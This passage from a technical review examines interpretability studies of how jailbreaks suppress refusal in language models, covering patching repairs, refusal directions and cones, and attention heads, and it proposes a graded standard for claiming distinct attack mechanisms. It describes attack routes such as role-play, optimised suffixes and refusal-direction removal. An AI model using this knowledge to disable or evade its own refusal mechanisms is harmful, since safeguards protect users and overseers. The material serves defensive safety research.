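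Here $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to the plain request and to the jailbreak, and KL measures how far apart they are. The jailbreak token's hidden state is $h_i$, and its partner's is $h_o$. The first bracket estimates how quickly the KL changes as the hidden state moves along $v$, and the second is how far it would move. LOCA makes the change with the most negative product, recalculates everything and repeats.

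In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight such changes in the early layers were enough on average to restore the first token of the refusal. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine in its later layers. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, generally failed even after 20 changes, so the choice of changes evidently matters.

A small repair doesn't have to reverse what the attack did. The smallest repair under both routes A and B of the worked model is to restore the refusal signal, so LOCA could give the same explanation for two distinct mechanisms if it searched only in layers where that signal is already present. In Llama, LOCA mostly changed template markers and punctuation in the middle layers, and tokens of the request in the early layers. Comparing attacks would therefore require searching at several depths. Kumar and Ahuja do not test whether different families of attack need different repairs.

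Kumar and Ahuja's case study shows how much the explanation can depend on the layer. For one role-play jailbreak on Llama, two changes at layer 11 restored the opening of a refusal: strengthening a feature that is active after harmful requests and weakening one related to writing code. This suggests that the attack hid the harm and made the request look like a programming task. At layer 3, restoring the opening took five changes, to features associated with things like website cookies and chemical companies. The last change completed the restoration even though it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

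The choice of tokens seems to matter less than the method implies. Pairing the jailbreak's tokens with random tokens from the plain request worked about as well as the original pairing. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, the repair may work by inserting a general sign of harm, and its success would not show that the attack had removed such a sign from the repaired token.

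### A first word is not a refusal

LOCA stops when the first token matches, but an answer can begin like a refusal and still give harmful help. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the answers to the plain request and to the jailbreak both began with "I", but the model declined the jailbreak at first and then complied. In another, the answer began with "I" because the prompt had asked for sections numbered with Roman numerals. LOCA has nothing to change in such cases because the first tokens already match.

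For Llama, the original refusal and the jailbroken answer began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 cases, most of which came from a few types of attack. This concentration matters more for comparing attacks than the overall rate of 10% suggests, because the measure could fail for one type and work for another. The two types would then seem to need different repairs even if they differed only in their opening words.

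Judging complete answers avoids the problem but takes longer. Kumar and Ahuja did this for 50 Llama prompts after 20 changes each, and LOCA still prevented more jailbreaks than the other methods. Chowdhury and colleagues had a judge read up to 256 tokens of each answer in their component tests.

### When the edit creates its own effect

An intervention can push a model into a state it would never reach on its own. In the worked model, adding 3 to $r$ repairs route C only by pushing the refusal signal past its normal value. Researchers can check for this by comparing the edited projection with the range that ordinary requests produce, and by reporting the result at a strength of exactly 1.

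Copying real hidden states is less likely than adding vectors to produce abnormal states, but it can still do so. Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching partly because it keeps hidden states within their normal range. But LOCA copies only some features of a hidden state, so the result is a mixture that neither prompt produced. Jiang and colleagues found that the original models wrote fluent text from the copied hidden states, but they caution that fluency doesn't show those states are normal for the model.

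Edits can also cause refusals indiscriminately. Chowdhury and colleagues shifted hidden states in all four models towards their average without the scenario, which reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points. The same edit increased refusal of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, as adding $r$ would. Replacing the outputs of the three heads in Llama raised benign refusal by only 0.4 points, but this is weak evidence that the edit is selective, because the role-play prompt had left few good answers to damage. Before the edit, only 14.3% of benign answers were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

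Interventions can also miss a real effect. General damage may have hidden one when Kabir and Tiganj's direction repair failed after fine-tuning. Other components can also hide an effect by compensating for the edit. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 1 to a refusal signal of 4, and the second increases its contribution to 3 whenever the first is silent. Silencing the first lowers the signal only to 3, and the model still refuses 84.1% of the time. A researcher might conclude that the first component hardly matters, although it normally supplies three quarters of the signal. Holding the second component at 1 during the test would reveal the first component's effect, because refusal would fall to 15.9%.

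Components in the same layer can also counteract each other. In Chowdhury and colleagues' held-out test, replacing the output of three selected attention heads lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points, but replacing the output of every head in layer 15 lowered it by only 37.2. Some of the other heads must have partly cancelled the effect, so a test of whole layers would have underestimated the effect of those three.

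The researchers also tested combined edits for the closing instructions, using 32 requests. Replacing the feed-forward module in layer 10 lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 points, replacing the three heads in layer 12 lowered it by 34.4, and replacing both lowered it by 53.1. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 75 points, which could mean that the module acts through the heads. To test this, they replaced the module's output while holding the heads at their original values. The module's effect did not change, so it apparently doesn't depend on those heads. The overlap may instead arise because either edit alone stops some of the same attacks, which count only once in the joint effect.

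## What should be shown before claiming distinct mechanisms

Restoring variables one at a time separates the attack routes in the worked model, but in real models several explanations may fit the same results equally well. Whether two attacks share a mechanism can also depend on how finely a researcher describes the model.

### When many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list and check each candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways that use different intermediate steps but give the same outputs. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another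 is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tried every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two recipes and searching the network for units that could hold each recipe's intermediate values. A match counted as perfect only if replacing the units' values always had the same effect on the network's output as changing the intermediate values had on the recipe's output. They found perfect matches for both recipes, 159 in total.

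The figure of 45,543 probably overstates the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count separately. The 159 matches are more troubling because they all passed an intervention test, which is stronger evidence than matching outputs.

It isn't clear how far this extends to large language models. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on the number of interpretations.

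In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in models that large, but argue that anyone who thinks so needs to show why.

They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to block an attack, but it is not enough to support a claim about distinct mechanisms. Suppose one team explains a role-play attack with one circuit, and another team explains a suffix attack with a different circuit. If both circuits fit both attacks, the teams have not shown that the attacks work through different mechanisms. Each team should therefore test its explanation on the other attack.

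Comparing two attacks doesn't require a unique explanation of either one. In the worked model, thousands of circuits might compute the harm signal. But if restoring that signal stops route A and not route B, any acceptable explanation has to account for the difference, no matter which circuit computes the signal.

### One direction, a cone or eleven directions

Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more directions by using a different search method. They started with a random vector, rather than a difference between averages, and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised directions whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless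 requests.

They then looked for several vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another such that every mixture with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen models, more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller ones.

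A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so the number of directions found doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, either. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the other direction at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once worked better, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual refusal direction.

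They interpret this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms, but removing more directions would also work better if each carried part of a single refusal signal. The criterion checks whether two directions affect each other, not whether both affect the same later variable. They also acknowledge training all the directions on the same target answers, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

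They did show that a prompt can suppress one of these directions. Suffixes optimised partly to do this jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But the optimisation also directly rewarded compliant answers, so suppressing the direction may not be why the suffixes worked.

A small change to the worked model shows why the count can be ambiguous. Suppose the refusal signal is the sum of two parts, $r = x_1 + x_2$, each normally 2 for a harmful request. The threshold is still 2.

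| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $r$ | Refusal rate | After restoring $x_1$ | After restoring $x_2$ | After restoring $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | −1 | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| Second attack | 2 | −1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A researcher who works with $x_1$ and $x_2$ will find two mechanisms, while a researcher who works only with $r$ will find one. The two researchers agree about every fact in the table but describe the model at different levels.

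Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show how much the level can matter. They extracted a refusal direction from each of 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. The sets included unsafe requests, requests for things the model cannot do, incomplete requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous, which models often refuse by mistake.

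In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Most of the directions were computed against the same baseline of harmless prompts. A shared baseline alone can produce a similarity of 0.5 between unrelated vectors, so the refusals may have even less in common than they appear to.

The directions looked much more alike when they were added. On a balanced set of 200 prompts, Gemma initially refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions raised both rates to at least 92%. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. For example, one extracted from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control knob, and that which direction is added mainly affects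 how the model refuses, not whether it does.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Rates close to 100% can't differ much. In Qwen, the direction from incomplete requests left the two rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

Removing the directions exposed larger differences. In Qwen, removing a single direction reversed from 0.9% to 73.5% of refusals, depending on the direction. In Gemma, no single direction reversed more than 14.1%. But a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 69.5 to 87.1% of refusals across the three models. The paper also says that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with its figures for the pooled prompts, where the same removal reversed only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals.

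Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama, the researchers also found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while a long tail of other features is used by only one or a few kinds. One could therefore report one mechanism (the knob), 11 (the directions) or a shared core with specialised additions. These results compare kinds of refusal, not kinds of attack, but the same ambiguity affects any claim that two attacks "both suppress refusal".

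Mechanisms can be described even more finely. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that a single jailbreak strategy may depend on different concepts for requests about violence and cyberattacks, so they explain one prompt at a time. At that level of detail, almost any two jailbreaks would differ, so calling their mechanisms distinct would be very uninformative.

The best solution is to name the variables. In the example above, "the attacks change different parts of the refusal signal but lower the same total" is true at both levels. Researchers should also choose the level before they see the results and use it for both attacks. Otherwise they could describe one attack by its effect on $r$ and the other by its effect on $x_2$, and mistake the change in description for a difference in mechanism.

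### Stating the assumptions

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that mechanistic interpretability papers often treat validation as identification. Validation measures an effect, such as how much the output changed after patching. To identify a mechanism, a paper must also explain why that effect is evidence for one mechanism rather than another.

They propose five rules for papers that make causal claims. Authors should say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy meant to identify the cause, and list their assumptions in a separate section. They should also test at least one assumption, say how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what result would count against it. Finally, they should discuss what follows if the main assumptions fail. The rules are modelled on econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate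 so that others can criticise them.

Lin and Liu list three common assumptions in patching: the patched components account for all the causal paths, patching doesn't activate a path that is normally dormant, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

The assumption about dormant paths is easy to overlook, and restorations along a direction depend on it. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. It is $(2, 0)$ for a plain harmful request and $(0, 0)$ under an attack. Later layers ignore the first number. The second would trigger a refusal if it rose above 0.5, but it stays at 0 in both cases, and the model refuses the plain request for some other reason. A researcher now restores the projection onto the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection is $\sqrt{2}$ for the plain request and 0 under the attack, so the repaired state is

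$$(0, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model refuses. The researcher restored a real difference between the two runs and brought refusals back, but they come from a number that the attack never changed. Restoring each number separately would expose the mistake. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2024, and Lin and Liu cite their work as an example of a problem that earlier disclosure might have revealed sooner.

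Lin and Liu audited two samples of papers to show how common the omission is. In the first, one coder examined 10 well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a validation result as causal support without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two distinguished them.

In the second, two coders judged 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements.

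The audit of 30 papers is weaker evidence than it looks. The coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions. Their agreement about disclosure was also low ($\kappa = 0.26$, where 0 is chance). The audit of 10 papers checked the main text, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and don't claim they are representative. They say their argument doesn't depend on these counts, which is fair, since a causal claim needs assumptions however many papers fail to state them.

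Lin and Liu also anticipate several objections. They reply that authors who regard interpretability as engineering and not as causal science can avoid causal language. Others may think formal disclosure is premature, but Lin and Liu don't require any particular theory of causation. They take more seriously the risk that authors will copy standard paragraphs into their papers, and they suggest that reviewers check whether the assumptions come with real tests.

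Some assumptions can't be fully tested. For example, no experiment on a model with billions of parameters can establish that a researcher has found every path to refusal. Disclosing such assumptions tells readers what hasn't been established, but doesn't provide the missing evidence.

### A matched control for each kind of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets a more specific standard by distinguishing four properties of an internal variable. A variable is present if hidden states contain information about it, and attributed if an effect linked to it is concentrated in a few components. It is perturbable if changing the hidden states at some point changes the output. It is causally used only if the output depends on the variable's own value. None of the three weaker properties establishes causal use.

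The experiments examined how models explain their own answers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three main models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue, but rarely mentioned it in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue at all, and paired each kind of evidence with a control that kept the procedure similar but removed the cue's identity.

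| Evidence | Matched control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The chosen components did 1.85 times as well, short of the required 2 |
| Hidden states copied from the answering run change the explanation | Hidden states from a run with a different cue | Effects of 0.194 and 0.189 |
| Editing a direction that predicts the cue changes the explanation | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels | The control reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect in Llama-3.2-3B |

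In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted the cue very well and had a larger effect than a random direction matched to the spread of the hidden states. A study with only that control would have reported a success, but comparison with a scrambled-label direction showed that most of the effect came from the fitting procedure rather than the cue.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion in one test. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random direction. Edit size could therefore explain the result. Scaling two vectors to the same length doesn't prevent this problem when the edit replaces or removes a projection, because the size of the edit then depends on the hidden state.

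*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that supply the opening of the model's answer, shows why such controls matter for refusal. Adding a harm direction at one layer restored 48% of refusals, while random directions at right angles to it restored 14% on average. On separate prompts, with a newly extracted direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm direction therefore has a real effect, but part of the 48% is due to general disturbance. Individual random directions restored anywhere from 0 to 60%, so a study that tried only one could have found it weaker or stronger than the harm direction. Replacing the whole hidden state restored every refusal, but the researchers attributed this to general disruption, based on a control that used hidden states from harmless requests.

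Eftekharizadeh's standard has its own weaknesses. As the paper acknowledges, scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the direction was fitted to, so the control differs from the original in more than the cue's identity. The rule that a control may reproduce no more than half of an effect is a matter of judgement. The effects were also tiny. The largest was 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue, and a real but weak influence might fail such a test.

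Under this standard, a positive result has to beat its control, but a negative result means only "not established", because the variable might act by a path the experiment missed. That is sensible for a single variable, but a claim of distinct mechanisms depends on negative results, because restoring the harm signal has to work under one attack and fail under the other.

Crossed interventions, which test each edit under both attacks, largely solve this problem. If an edit restores refusals under one attack, its failure at the same strength under the other is more informative, because the edit evidently can work. An equivalence test can then show that any remaining effect is small. The failure could still have another cause, such as general damage to an altered model, so each attack also needs an edit that restores refusals.

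### A graded standard

The new standard below combines these proposals with the tests that earlier studies used or omitted. It has six grades, each listed with the strongest wording it permits about two attacks, X and Y.

| Grade | What researchers have to show | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched outcomes | Rates of harmful compliance are equal within a margin chosen in advance | "X and Y are about equally effective on these requests." |
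| 2. Controlled separation | Hidden states still differ after controls for format, length, topic and other surface features | "X and Y leave different traces, which these surface features don't explain." |
| 3. Validated variable | A variable that influences refusal differs between the attacks | "X and Y have different effects on this variable, which influences refusal." |
| 4. Crossed interventions | Restoring one variable stops X but not Y, and restoring another stops Y but not X | "At the strengths tested, X and Y depend on different variables." |
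| 5. One mechanism ruled out | No model in which X and Y change a single variable by different amounts fits the results across a range of strengths | "X and Y work by distinct mechanisms in this model, at this level of description." |
| 6. Replication | The pattern recurs with new prompts, new random seeds and other models | "These families of attack work by distinct mechanisms in models like these." |

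Each wording assumes that the earlier grades also hold. A study that skips a grade can still be informative, but it should leave out any claim that the missing test would have supported. For example, a crossed result without matched outcomes doesn't justify saying that two equally effective attacks differ internally.

For grade 3, researchers should choose the variable before they compare the attacks. They should show that changing it alters the model's answers more than a matched control does, and report the size of the edits. If they claim the variable represents harm, they need evidence that it changes the model's judgement of harm, not just its willingness to answer.

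Grade 4 doesn't necessarily require a large experiment. In the worked model, restoring the harm signal raises refusal by 82 points under route A and has no effect under route B. With 100 prompts per condition, an equivalence test with a margin of 20 points would have about a 97% chance of confirming that the effect under route B is small. That margin is reasonable when the contrasting effect is 82 points, though it would be too wide for showing that two attacks are equally effective.

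Grade 5 is necessary because attacks that differ only in strength can produce what looks like a crossed result. Suppose X and Y both lower the same upstream variable, X moderately and Y severely. Two parts of the refusal signal depend on that variable. One falls by 3 after a moderate drop and can't fall further. The other falls by 5, but only after a severe drop. Without an attack, $r - t$ is 2, so X brings it to −1 and Y to −6.

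| Intervention | Refusal under X | Refusal under Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | Almost 0% |
| Restore the part that falls early | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Restore the part that falls late | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Each repair has a noticeable effect under only one attack, even though the attacks differ only in how far they lower one variable. A researcher could check for this by weakening Y until its refusal rate is also 15.9%. Y would then behave exactly like X and respond to the same repair. Attacks through routes A and B would still respond to different repairs at every strength.

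Matching outcomes guards against the same mistake, except near a refusal rate of zero, where the floor effect can hide large differences in strength. Researchers can vary an attack's strength by applying a hidden-state edit partially, saving copies of a model at different points in its training, or leaving out parts of a prompt, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with role-play.

For grade 6, researchers should repeat every step that involves chance with new seeds, including the training of altered models. If a pattern appears in one model but not in another, the claim about the first model may still be true, but the paper has to name that model when it makes the claim.

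Researchers who find this standard too demanding should use the more modest wording that the lower grades permit, rather than relax what "distinct mechanisms" means. Some don't need the higher grades. A developer who finds that a repair for X doesn't stop Y already has good reason to add a second defence without reaching grade 5. Outsiders can't reach the higher grades with a proprietary model, because they can't change its hidden states.

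### The main studies by this standard

The table applies the standard to nine studies. "In part" means a study included some version of the test but lacked an important control or comparison.

| Study | Models | Furthest point reached | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Seven, 3B to 14B | Repairs that work, but no crossed test | One vector can stop many kinds of attack. |
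| Kirch and colleagues | Five, 3B to 8B | Below grade 2 | Probes for success often fail on unseen attacks. |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three, 7B and 8B | Grade 3 in part, without controls for format | Suffixes leave the harm reading high more often than persuasion does. |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Below grade 2, without controls for format | Persona and rewriting attacks show opposite harm and refusal readings. |
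| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Below grade 3, with no head restored | Suffixes and mutated templates mainly affect different heads. |
| Leong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Grade 2 in part, with similar outcomes but no stated margin | Two fine-tuning attacks leave different traces on the same prompts. |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Grade 4 in part, with only one of two repairs | Models altered in different ways respond differently to one repair. |
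| Chowdhury and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Grade 4 in part, within one role-play | Its scenario and instructions act partly through different components. |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three, 2B and 3B | Grade 3 in part, comparing models and not attacks | Models that refuse equally often can react differently to the same push. |

Some of these entries involve judgement. Kabir and Tiganj avoid most surface confounds by giving the same prompts to every altered model, as do Leong and colleagues, but in both studies the training methods differed in more ways than the one intended. Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to a full crossed test, but they compare two parts of one attack rather than two attacks.

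Several studies could support stronger claims with a modest addition. Chua and colleagues need to add the control that puts harmless requests in the same attack formats. Kabir and Tiganj need a second repair, one that works after fine-tuning but not after direction removal.
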